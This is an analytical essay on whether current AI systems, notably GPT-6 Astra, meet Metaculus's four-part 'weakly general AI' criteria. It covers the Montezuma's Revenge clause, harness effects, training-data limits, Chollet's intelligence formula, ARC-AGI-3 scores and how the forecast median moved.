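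The moves require precise timing. *Mind-Studio* found that after an input to the right, the explorer needs seven more frames without input to reach the top of a jump. The whole sequence takes 0.13 seconds. A model that spends several seconds on each decision can't react at that speed, so it has to plan a series of inputs and predict where the explorer and the skull will be.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen, managed only a simplified version of Montezuma's Revenge and struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The post's author chose the game because he regarded it as the main criterion keeping the weakly general AI question open.

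GPT-6 Astra, which became OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, got much further. Joey Krug published a run from that month in which, he says, the model reached level 3. He also says the game often stood still while the model reasoned, and that he is unsure whether the run meets the fine print of the Metaculus question. His doubt is reasonable, because reaching level 3 is weaker evidence than it seems.

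### Whether level 3 means all 24 rooms

The 2019 Go-Explore paper pointed out that a player can finish the first level without visiting every room. Consistent with this, the agent in some of Carlson's runs reached the rooms around a particular room without entering it. A system could therefore clear two levels and still fail the criterion. This is especially likely for an efficient player, because detours take time and risk lives.

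A full recording would show whether the model visited every room, since viewers could check the rooms against a map. If it missed some, testers could ask it to visit them. A model that can clear the level could probably do this, but the missed rooms might contain hazards that the shorter route avoids.

The clause also doesn't specify whether the system has to visit all 24 rooms in a single game. Researchers often report the total rooms an agent has found over its whole training, and "explore all 24 rooms" could reasonably mean that. Requiring a single game is a better test of whether the system has learned to play, because it has to stay alive through all 24 rooms.

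### Whether paused time counts

Pauses make a large difference to the total time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a run very similar to Krug's, in which an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game *Portal*. The game stayed paused while the model worked out a sequence of inputs, then resumed to carry them out. The full recording lasted about 24 hours, or about two hours with the pauses edited out. The model made 3,336 tool calls, about one every 26 seconds, and each accounted for roughly two seconds of play.

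If the limit counts only the time the game is running, a model playing at that ratio could take 1,200 hours, or 50 days, to use up its 100 hours. If it also counts pauses, the model would get only about eight hours of actual play. Krug published his run in the same month that Astra became available, so at a similar ratio the run could not have used 100 hours of game time unless he ran several copies at once.

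The first reading fits the wording better. "Equivalent of" real-time play suggests converting the amount of play into hours at normal speed, regardless of how long the run actually takes. Reinforcement learning researchers count this way too. Their emulators pause between frames while the agent chooses an action, so a rule against pausing would disqualify almost every result in the field.

Someone could object that pausing changes the task. The original Atari 2600 has no pause button, and much of the game's difficulty for people comes from having to react in time. A player who can stop for half a minute before each jump is playing something closer to a puzzle. The emulator's pauses don't matter for a small agent that chooses in milliseconds, since it could keep up with the real console, but Astra couldn't keep up without them. The objection is stronger under "standard controls" than under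 the time limit, though the clause doesn't explicitly rule out pauses under either.

### What the harness supplied

A language model can't play an Atari game by itself. It needs a harness, the software that sends it the screen, carries out its inputs and stores its notes. Whether a run meets the criterion depends partly on what else the harness provides:

| Feature of the harness | Effect on the criterion |
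|---|---|
| Screenshots | Allowed |
| The explorer's coordinates, read from memory | Breaks "just visual inputs" |
| Saved states to retry a jump | Breaks "standard controls" |
| Notes and maps that the model writes itself | Probably allowed, as part of the system |
| A map or route written by a person | Not covered explicitly |

In the *Portal* run, the harness gave Astra the player's position along with the screenshots. Doing the same in *Montezuma's Revenge* would violate the visual-input clause, and it would help a great deal, because a few pixels can decide whether a jump succeeds.

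Harnesses can strongly affect results even when they supply no information about the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested the model with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that let it carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

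A model may also write its own harness. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes what he believes is the first recorded win by a language model at NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. He had spent months designing harnesses by hand, but the model, Astra, built the winning one, and he neither wrote nor read any of its code. The harness included helper programs for tedious tasks and files for the model's notes. Tools that a model builds from only the screen and the controls are easier to count as part of a "unified" system than tools that a person designed for one game.

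### Practice before the run

An outsider can check the number of hours in a published run much more easily than the number of SAT exams in a training set, because the emulator counts frames and the operator can publish the log. But the log covers only the play that the operator saw, and the limit applies to all the play the system learned from.

Earlier attempts should count toward the 100 hours if the model keeps anything from them. Astra came close to winning NetHack on its first attempt and succeeded on its third. If an operator saves the model's notes from a failed game and gives them to the model for the next one, the hours in both games contributed to the result. Abandoned runs with a different prompt are harder to classify, because the operator may have learned more from them than the model did.

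Only OpenAI knows whether Astra practised the game during training, and, as with the ten-exam limit, an outsider could not confirm compliance without the company's records. Atari emulators are free and widely used in reinforcement learning, and a developer training a model to use computers might well include them. A thousand copies of *Montezuma's Revenge* running at normal speed would use up the 100 hours in six minutes. OpenAI's work on the game in 2018 shows that the company had the means to train a model on it, but not that it did so with Astra.

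### Whether reading counts as learning

Players have been writing about *Montezuma's Revenge* for four decades. If a model is trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes walkthroughs that list the rooms in order and explain where each key goes. The model may therefore start its first game with a description of the route that Go-Explore needed tens of millions of frames to find.

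The wording leaves unclear whether the system may read about the game. The SAT clause originally limited what could be in the training data, while the Atari clause limits only hours of play. This suggests that reading is allowed, since the author could have restricted study material here too. But the phrase "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" comes directly after the requirement to "learn" the game. If the phrase describes how the system learns as well as how it plays, written walkthroughs are forbidden. In January 2020, game-playing agents generally didn't read, so the author may not have considered that one could learn from text.

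People also read guides, and we still say they have learned the game, because they have to make the moves themselves. Kenny chose NetHack because knowing what to do there is very different from doing it, and GPT-4o's score of zero shows the same gap in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model that reaches level 3 must have learned the timing, whether from practice in training, from trial and error during the run, or by working it out from the screen during the pauses.

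But reading removes most of what made the game a test of exploration. Researchers chose *Montezuma's Revenge* because an agent had to find a long route without being told that it existed. The technology site tbreak makes a similar objection to the *Portal* run, because players have extensively documented that game's rooms, mechanics and solutions. Astra's NetHack win was also "open book", and the model had access to the game's source code. It could look up the rules but not the route, because NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game. The map in *Montezuma's Revenge* never changes, so a model can look up the route as well.

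ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence that Astra can learn games it hasn't read about. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar environments, wrote them down in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Those environments wait for the player's next move, though, so they test the discovery of rules and goals but not the split-second timing an Atari game requires.

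An altered version of *Montezuma's Revenge* would combine the two. An experimenter could rearrange the 24 rooms, move the keys and change which doors they open, but keep the physics and controls the same. Walkthroughs would then no longer help Astra find the route, but general knowledge about keys and skulls still would, as it does for people. The experimenter could give Astra both versions with the same harness and compare the hours of play it needs to explore each. If Astra needs only slightly longer on the altered map, reading the walkthroughs made little difference. If it explores the original in two hours but is still lost in the altered version after 100, its success on the original owes more to the walkthroughs than to play.

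## Why a test of general ability might limit training data

Someone who only wants to know whether a system can do SAT mathematics has no reason to ask how it learned. The data limits in the Metaculus question make sense only if its tests are meant to show something wider. The argument for such limits has three steps:

1. Enough data about a task can make a system skilled at that task without making it better at anything else.
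2. General intelligence is the ability to gain new skills from little data.
3. A test of general intelligence therefore has to fix the amount of data a system learns from, or at least measure it.

Good evidence supports the first step, but the second is a definition, and people who reject it have less reason to accept the conclusion.

### How data buys skill

The best-known version of the argument comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He writes that developers can raise a system's skill at a task either by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on more examples.

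His simplest illustration is a lookup program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited recordings, this program could play any video game well, but it would still have almost no ability to handle a situation unlike the ones it had stored.

Real systems have shown a milder form of this weakness. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the strategy game *Dota 2* and beat top players, but only in a version limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its release to the public.

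*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar comparison for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played itself for 60,000 years. The post generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. AlphaStar therefore needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as the professional.

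Chollet explains why people nonetheless took such victories as signs of general intelligence. A strong human player must have learned chess using abilities that are useful for many other things, and in the 1970s researchers expected that a chess program would need those abilities too. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and nothing in it was useful beyond similar board games.

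### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a given range of tasks, and leaving out some detail, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

"Skill" is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and "value" is how much we care about solving it. The other three terms measure information by the length of computer programs. H(a) is the length of the shortest program that produces a, and H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work from. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, then:

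- Priors are the share of S that the system already contains before training, or [H(S) − H(S | system)] ÷ H(S).
- Experience is the amount of new, relevant information in the training data, added up over every step of training and divided by H(S).
- Difficulty is the share of S that is still missing when you have both the untrained system and T, the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly. That is H(S | T, system) ÷ H(S).

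The full formula also allows for luck in training, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.

For example, suppose a system has to label points on a line, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". If the test includes −0.1, and the right label is true, this rule fails and has to be changed, so the task has some difficulty. If the rule had worked on every test point, the difficulty would be zero, and success would not be a sign of intelligence under this definition.

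### Two systems with the same SAT score

Suppose two systems both score 700 in SAT mathematics. System A trained on five SAT exams, and system B trained on five thousand, nearly all of them imitations because too few real exams exist. Let value and skill equal 1 for both systems, and let both start with 30% of the solution built in. The other numbers are invented.

Each of A's five exams supplies 4% of the solution, so its experience is 0.2. The real exam is fairly different from those five, which gives a difficulty of 0.5. After five thousand exams hardly anything in the real one is new, so B's difficulty is only 0.05. B's experience depends on how quickly it learns:

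| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, five exams | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| B, slow learner, 5,000 exams | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.009 |
| B, fast learner, 5,000 exams | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts the same information again each time the system fails to absorb it. The fast learner got everything it needed from the first five exams, so the other 4,995 add nothing to its experience. Its result is still ten times lower than A's because so little of the test was new to it, even though it may learn just as well as A.

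The number of exams is therefore a crude proxy for experience, and the ten-exam limit would have disqualified both versions of B. The limit also didn't restrict priors, since it allowed any amount of other mathematics. Whether a textbook read in pretraining counts as priors or experience for a language model is unclear, but the formula adds the two together, so the distinction matters less than it might seem.

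Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet also thinks measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, setting a fixed level of skill, and finding which system reaches it with the least experience.

He claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. Someone who learns slowly but has vast knowledge and sound judgement might still count as intelligent. Under a looser definition like that, a data limit is one of several useful controls, not a requirement.

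### Preparation, schooling and evolution

Preparing for the SAT seems to help students only a little, so the fact that they prepare is a weak objection to the ten-exam limit. In a 2009 review of the research for an association of American admissions counsellors, Derek Briggs estimated that coaching adds about 10 to 20 points in mathematics, or roughly one or two more correct answers. In 2017 the College Board reported that students who spent 20 hours on Khan Academy's free SAT course gained an average of 115 points on the whole exam, against about 60 for students who didn't use it. The students who took the course chose to practise, so motivation may explain some of the difference.

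Machines can gain much more from practice than students do. RoBERTa rose from chance to 79% accuracy on WinoGrande after training on similar questions. But it was a 2019 model with little besides that training to rely on. A current model that solves new competition problems may gain about as little from old SAT papers as a student does, in which case limiting its training data would change hardly any results.

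A deeper objection is that evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and if that counts as training data, humans have had far more of it than any model. Chollet replies that evolution passes on very little information, because it can only record facts that affect survival and stay true for a very long time. He adds that humans share much of this information with other primates. He lists four kinds of inborn knowledge: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He thinks a fair test should assume only these.

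That reply works for abstract puzzles, but not for the SAT. Students take the exam after a decade or more of schooling, so some of the learning it measures took place long before their first practice paper. A fair data limit would have to allow a machine its own schooling, as the original criterion did by permitting other mathematics in the training data. But by one common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains more than 100,000 times as much, although a word count leaves out everything the child has seen and touched.

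### When only the result matters

Most users don't care how a system learned. A company that wants software to mark algebra homework will buy whatever marks it best. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is the right measure when you only want the system to do that task. He thinks this measure fails when a system has to handle situations its makers didn't plan for, or take on new work without their help.

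*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* goes further and argues that hardly any real task stays fixed. *StarCraft* players keep inventing strategies, and some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because opponents who played it repeatedly learned its habits. A person who "can play" the game can adapt to a new strategy, so a system that can't adapt "can play" only in a weaker sense.

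I find this persuasive about what a skill is, but it doesn't follow that a system trained on huge amounts of data must be a slow learner afterwards. The post assumed that heavy training and slow learning go together, and largely for that reason put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who tried them. Its training must have used an enormous amount of data, and some of that data seems to have given it an ability to learn.

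The most serious problem for a limit on training data is that data could give a model learning ability as well as narrow skill. If so, a model that exceeds the limit may be the kind of system the limit was meant to identify. The important measure would then be how much new data the trained model needs to learn something unfamiliar.

### Models trained under real limits

Another practical objection is that a limit nobody can check is useless, because a careless developer passes as easily as a careful one. The ten-exam limit had this problem, but not every limit does, and researchers have trained several models under restrictions they set in advance.

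The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a smaller division. Its organisers reported that the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and basic language understanding, which are very different from SAT mathematics, but the result shows that a model can do without much of the usual data for some purposes.

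The contest's budget also had a loophole, because it limited how many different words a model could learn from but not how many times it could train on them. In the second year the organisers found that entries which used more computation tended to score higher, so developers were still improving their models with more computation instead of more text. From 2025 the rules allowed at most ten passes through the data. An SAT limit would have the same loophole, since a developer could train on nine exams a thousand times each.

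A strict cut-off date is easier to state. Ranke-4B, a family of small language models that researchers announced in late 2025, includes one trained only on text from before 1914. Students first took the SAT in 1926, so that model meets the ten-exam limit, provided the dates on its sources are right. But such an early cut-off excludes nearly all modern text. The Ranke models were trained on 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the size of a 15-trillion-token training set.

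Filtering out one subject has much smaller drawbacks. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material did not easily restore the knowledge, but the filtered models could still use the relevant information when it was in the prompt.

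A developer could presumably filter out SAT exams at a similar cost, so expense is a weak reason not to try. Removing the exams would have a different effect, because the model would still train on the rest of mathematics. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a developer can remove a whole subject from a model's knowledge, but it does not estimate how much a model's SAT score depends on training on SAT papers.

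### Keeping the test new instead

The alternative is to let developers train on whatever they like but keep the test hidden from them. Chollet took this approach in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted a game "for which it is not possible to practice in advance", so he made every task different and kept 200 of them private.

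Developers did find a way to practise for the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run them, describes the method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A language model writes new puzzles in the same format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that a private puzzle is no longer very new. The foundation believes that this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, whether on purpose or not. In one run it cites as evidence, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the grids' colours by their correct names. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so the model must have already learned the colour code.

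ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few possible actions, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the 110 private ones are deliberately harder and work differently. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

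The score measures how quickly the player learns. For each level it compares h, the number of actions taken by a fairly good human player, with a, the number taken by the AI:

level score = [h ÷ a]², with h ÷ a capped at 1.15.

An AI that takes 100 actions to finish a level where the person took 10 scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a game's total score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels the AI completed. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

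This makes percentage scores on ARC-AGI-3 easy to misread. Under the rule published in April, a system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or score about the same by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the last one in each game. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished, so a typical person might well fail some of the games.

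### How long a new test stays new

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two leading models. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, in July, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that the model was also developed after the format was public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern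 fits training on that genre of game.

Private questions can't prevent this, just as a new SAT paper doesn't stop a model from practising on old ones. The foundation tries to discourage it by not counting scores on the public games and by excluding systems built specially for the test. It can enforce that exclusion much more easily against an outside team's software than against a company's unpublished training data. There is also a smaller risk that private games will leak, because ARC Prize tests commercial models by sending 55 of them through the developer's own servers.

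### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two results for Astra, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a Provider Adapter. The main difference is that only the adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

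| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More thinking made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. It also mattered much more in the Standard harness, where the model may have to work out again what it has forgotten, than in the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

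With some harnesses, the higher score is a product of clever software. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game.

The adapter contains no such strategy. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the developer reports them along with the cost. OpenAI had used two such settings to get 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol. A person playing these games also remembers what they were just thinking, so the 99.9% is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The 62.7% is the fairer comparison with other models, and the matching figure for Sol is 7.8%,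 from the same kind of harness. Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two comparisons.

ARC Prize did not declare Astra AGI on the basis of either score. TNW quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI" and co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and silent, turn-based grid games test a small part of that range. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, and the foundation expects to build a new version whenever models close the gap on the old one.

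*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the original ARC puzzles were a very specific kind of problem, since each had one correct answer and a simplest rule to find. ARC-AGI-3 is broader, but a program can still check whether the player has won. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", where success is harder to check.

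The result is still better evidence of fast learning than an SAT score or a finished Atari game, because it is based on the number of moves a system needs to master something new. In a comment that OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize highlighted how efficiently Astra learns new environments. Under Chollet's guidelines, a test should also have a measured link between success on it and success at real work. Astra had been on sale for about a month by early October, which is little time to establish that link.

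## Whether the criteria have been met, and who decides

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI was still open in October 2026. A page of the site's AI questions from that month labels finished questions "Resolved", but not this one. Neither Metaculus nor Aguirre seems to have commented on the question's status since GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The question stays open until somebody demonstrates a system that can pass or its developers credibly claim to have one, so such a system may already exist.

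### The claim that three of the four are met

On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted that leading models had already met most of the criteria, Blockchain News reported. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, and said that only an Atari game from 1984 was left. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, repeated the claim but had to guess which game he meant.

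The tally looks weaker next to the wording of the question:

| Requirement | Claimed pass | What nobody has shown for that system |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | That it reliably passes with informed judges and longer conversations |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | A score of 90% on WinoGrande, where its best was 77.7% |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | That it can work from images of the pages (and, originally, that it trained on fewer than ten exams) |
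| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | All 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play |
| One unified system | None | All of the above |

The Winograd entry is a mistake, while the Turing and SAT entries are real results obtained under easier conditions than the criteria set. Anyone with access to a current model could close some of the gaps by testing it on WinoGrande, which would take an afternoon, or by giving it scanned SAT pages. A proper Turing test would be harder to run because it needs judges, human volunteers and many long conversations.

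The three passes also came from three different systems, released in 2020, 2023 and 2025. GPT-3 handled only text, so it could not have read an exam page or seen a game. But newer models can usually do what older ones could, and GPT-4.5 would probably have passed the SAT too. Mollick's tally is therefore fair evidence that one model could pass several of the tests, though nobody had shown one doing so.

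### What "unified" excludes

The "unified" clause is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs. In Metaculus' original text, the author added that he wasn't really requiring "introspection", so the explanation of an SAT answer has to come from the same system but doesn't have to accurately describe how the system found the answer.

The clause rules out combining GPT-3 and Agent57, the two main examples in *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020. GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games, and Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation.

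A single network is harder to rule out. A developer could fine-tune one language model on 40,000 WinoGrande questions, a few thousand SAT problems, chat logs full of typing errors, and 99 hours of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would have one set of parameters and could talk about all four tasks, but it might be hopeless at a fifth. DeepMind took a similar approach in 2022 with Gato, a single network trained to play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs.

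A panel could reject such a system because the author also wrote that it should be "applicable to many problems", though he didn't specify how many or which. The panel could apply the phrase by adding a task that the developer didn't know about, such as a different Atari game with its own 100 hours. But a system that failed the extra task would still have met all four numbered criteria, and its developer could reasonably complain. The problem is less pressing for today's leading models, since people already use them for thousands of different jobs.

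The question calls for a single software *system*, not a single model, so a model with a harness can qualify in principle, since a harness is software. It is unclear how much the harness is allowed to contribute. In ARC Prize's tests, the harness made a difference of 37 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. When that benchmark came out, the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses because, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score should reflect the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. ARC Prize also expected the best harness ideas to be built into the models eventually, as happened with prompts that tell a model to reason step by step. A rule against harnesses would therefore exclude a feature only until it was built into a model.

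A better rule for "unified" might require one general harness for all four tests, such as software that shows images, passes on inputs and stores notes. A hand-drawn map of the pyramid for one test and a list of human-sounding excuses for another are closer to the specialised parts the author wanted to exclude.

Even this rule leaves a difficult case, in which a model that can run code trains a small game-playing program and gives it the controls. That program would be a specialised sub-system, but the model would have made it, much as Astra built its own NetHack harness. The program's practice would at least have to count towards the 100 hours.

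### What a developer's statement would have to cover

No public demonstration has covered all four tests, so the question may be more likely to resolve through a "confident credible statement" from a developer. Read literally, the criteria require the developer to state that an existing system is "able to satisfy these criteria", but not to run a Loebner-style final or any other test. However, the question's title has always included the word "tested", which is hard to reconcile with a claim based on no results.

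A statement that a sceptic could check would have to give at least:

- the exact model and harness, with any differences between the tests;
- the length and number of the Turing test conversations, who the judges were, and how often they chose the system as the human;
- the Winograd dataset, the score and the method of asking the questions;
- the SAT paper, the form in which the system received it, and the score needed to match that year's 75th percentile;
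- the rooms visited in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the information the harness supplied, and the total hours of play, including any during training.

Outsiders could repeat most of these tests with a commercial model, but only the developer knows how much Atari the system played during training. The current wording would not require the developer to count the SAT exams in the training data.

### Why the talk of an "AGI era" doesn't settle it

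OpenAI's claims for Astra in September concerned AGI rather than the four tests for weakly general AI. At a news conference on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and added, "I think it might be about this model." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats this as the company's position, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

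Brockman's remark would not count as a confident statement, since he said "might", and he didn't mention any of the four criteria. OpenAI's Charter instead requires an AGI to work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard lists some relevant scores for Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps. These scores aren't enough to determine whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, because the Charter sets no pass mark and the figures don't compare Astra with people doing the same work.

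A system could meet either definition and fail the other. A model that did most office work better than people would fail the Metaculus Turing test if it always admitted to being an AI, and a model that passed all four Metaculus tests might be a poor accountant.

Marcus, who disputed Brockman's claim the same day, complained that enthusiasts had got an early look at Astra and sceptics had not. He was also disappointed that so little was known about how it works. Both complaints would apply to a statement about the four criteria if outsiders couldn't repeat the tests.

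### How a panel could vote

Contested claims go to Aguirre and his two AI experts, but the text doesn't specify who has to object, or on what grounds, for a claim to count as contested. With so many details left open, someone would almost certainly contest the first serious claim.

The three members vote on whether the system satisfies the criteria as a whole, which can give a different result from a vote on each criterion. Suppose one member doubts the Turing test result, another doubts the Atari run, and the third accepts everything:

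| | Turing | Winograd | SAT | Atari | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A majority accepts each criterion, but the claim still fails by two votes to one. A developer with four fairly good results could lose this way, so it would do better to leave no room for doubt about any of them.

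Any panel of experts can be accused of bias. One user refused to bet on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that was to settle by agreement among "industry experts", because he considered such experts biased. Aguirre's panel has the advantage that the method for choosing its members has been public since 2020.

The panel might also have to choose the date. The question settles on the first day that the system "and its capabilities" were publicly described. If OpenAI proved in 2027 that the original Astra could pass, the wording would allow either 3 September 2026, when the company first described the model, or the day in 2027 when it first reported the four results. Forecasters' scores would depend on the choice.

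### How the forecast moved

The median forecast is the date by which forecasters give the event an even chance. The Decoder reported that it fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 recorded a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 when it opened. Both dates passed without the question being settled.

The table uses dated copies of Metaculus' pages. The "middle half" leaves out the earliest and latest quarters of the probability.

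| Date of copy | Median | Middle half | Months until median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Dec 2025 – May 2030 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Jan 2026 – June 2030 | 20 |
| 30 September 2025 | 21 November 2027 | – | 26 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | – | 24 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | – | 25 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Nov 2026 – Mar 2032 | 24 |
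| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | 25 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Sept 2026 – Nov 2029 | about 10 |

An older copy, from before July 2025, has a median of 21 October 2027. The median date therefore moved closer in the first half of 2025, got later for about a year, and then got almost a year earlier between July and October 2026.

### Why the date receded while models improved

Some of the delay follows from arithmetic. From September 2025 to July 2026, the median forecast stayed about two years away. This would happen if forecasters always saw a 2.8% chance of the event in the coming month. The chance of waiting more than 24 months would then be 0.972²⁴, or about 50%, whatever the starting date. Each month without a settlement would push the median back by a month, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

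The July 2025 forecast shows how large this effect can be. It put a quarter of the probability before 28 December 2025. Once that day had passed without a qualifying system, the new median should have been the date by which

25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%

of the original probability fell. That date lies between the old median, 2 May 2027, and the start of the last quarter, 9 May 2030. The midpoint is November 2028, but forecasts usually thin out over time, so mid-2028 is a better guess. The actual median in February 2026 was February 2028. If anything, then, forecasters had become slightly more hopeful about progress, although the date had receded by nine months. The calculation treats the crowd as a single person and assumes that no qualifying system had already appeared unnoticed, so it is only a rough check.

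The other explanations are conjecture. Forecasters may have come to believe that models could pass but that no company would bother to show it. They may also have lost faith in benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people who think benchmarks are a poor proxy for human-level AI can expect it to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. But the Metaculus criteria are benchmarks, so doubts about benchmarks are a reason to change a forecast of AGI, not a forecast of when these four tests will be passed. If those doubts did move the median, some forecasters were not forecasting the question as written.

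A general shift in opinion among forecasters could explain part of the drift in 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that several well-known forecasters, including Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also moved their AGI dates later between 2025 and 2026. But everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier, while the Metaculus median was still moving later.

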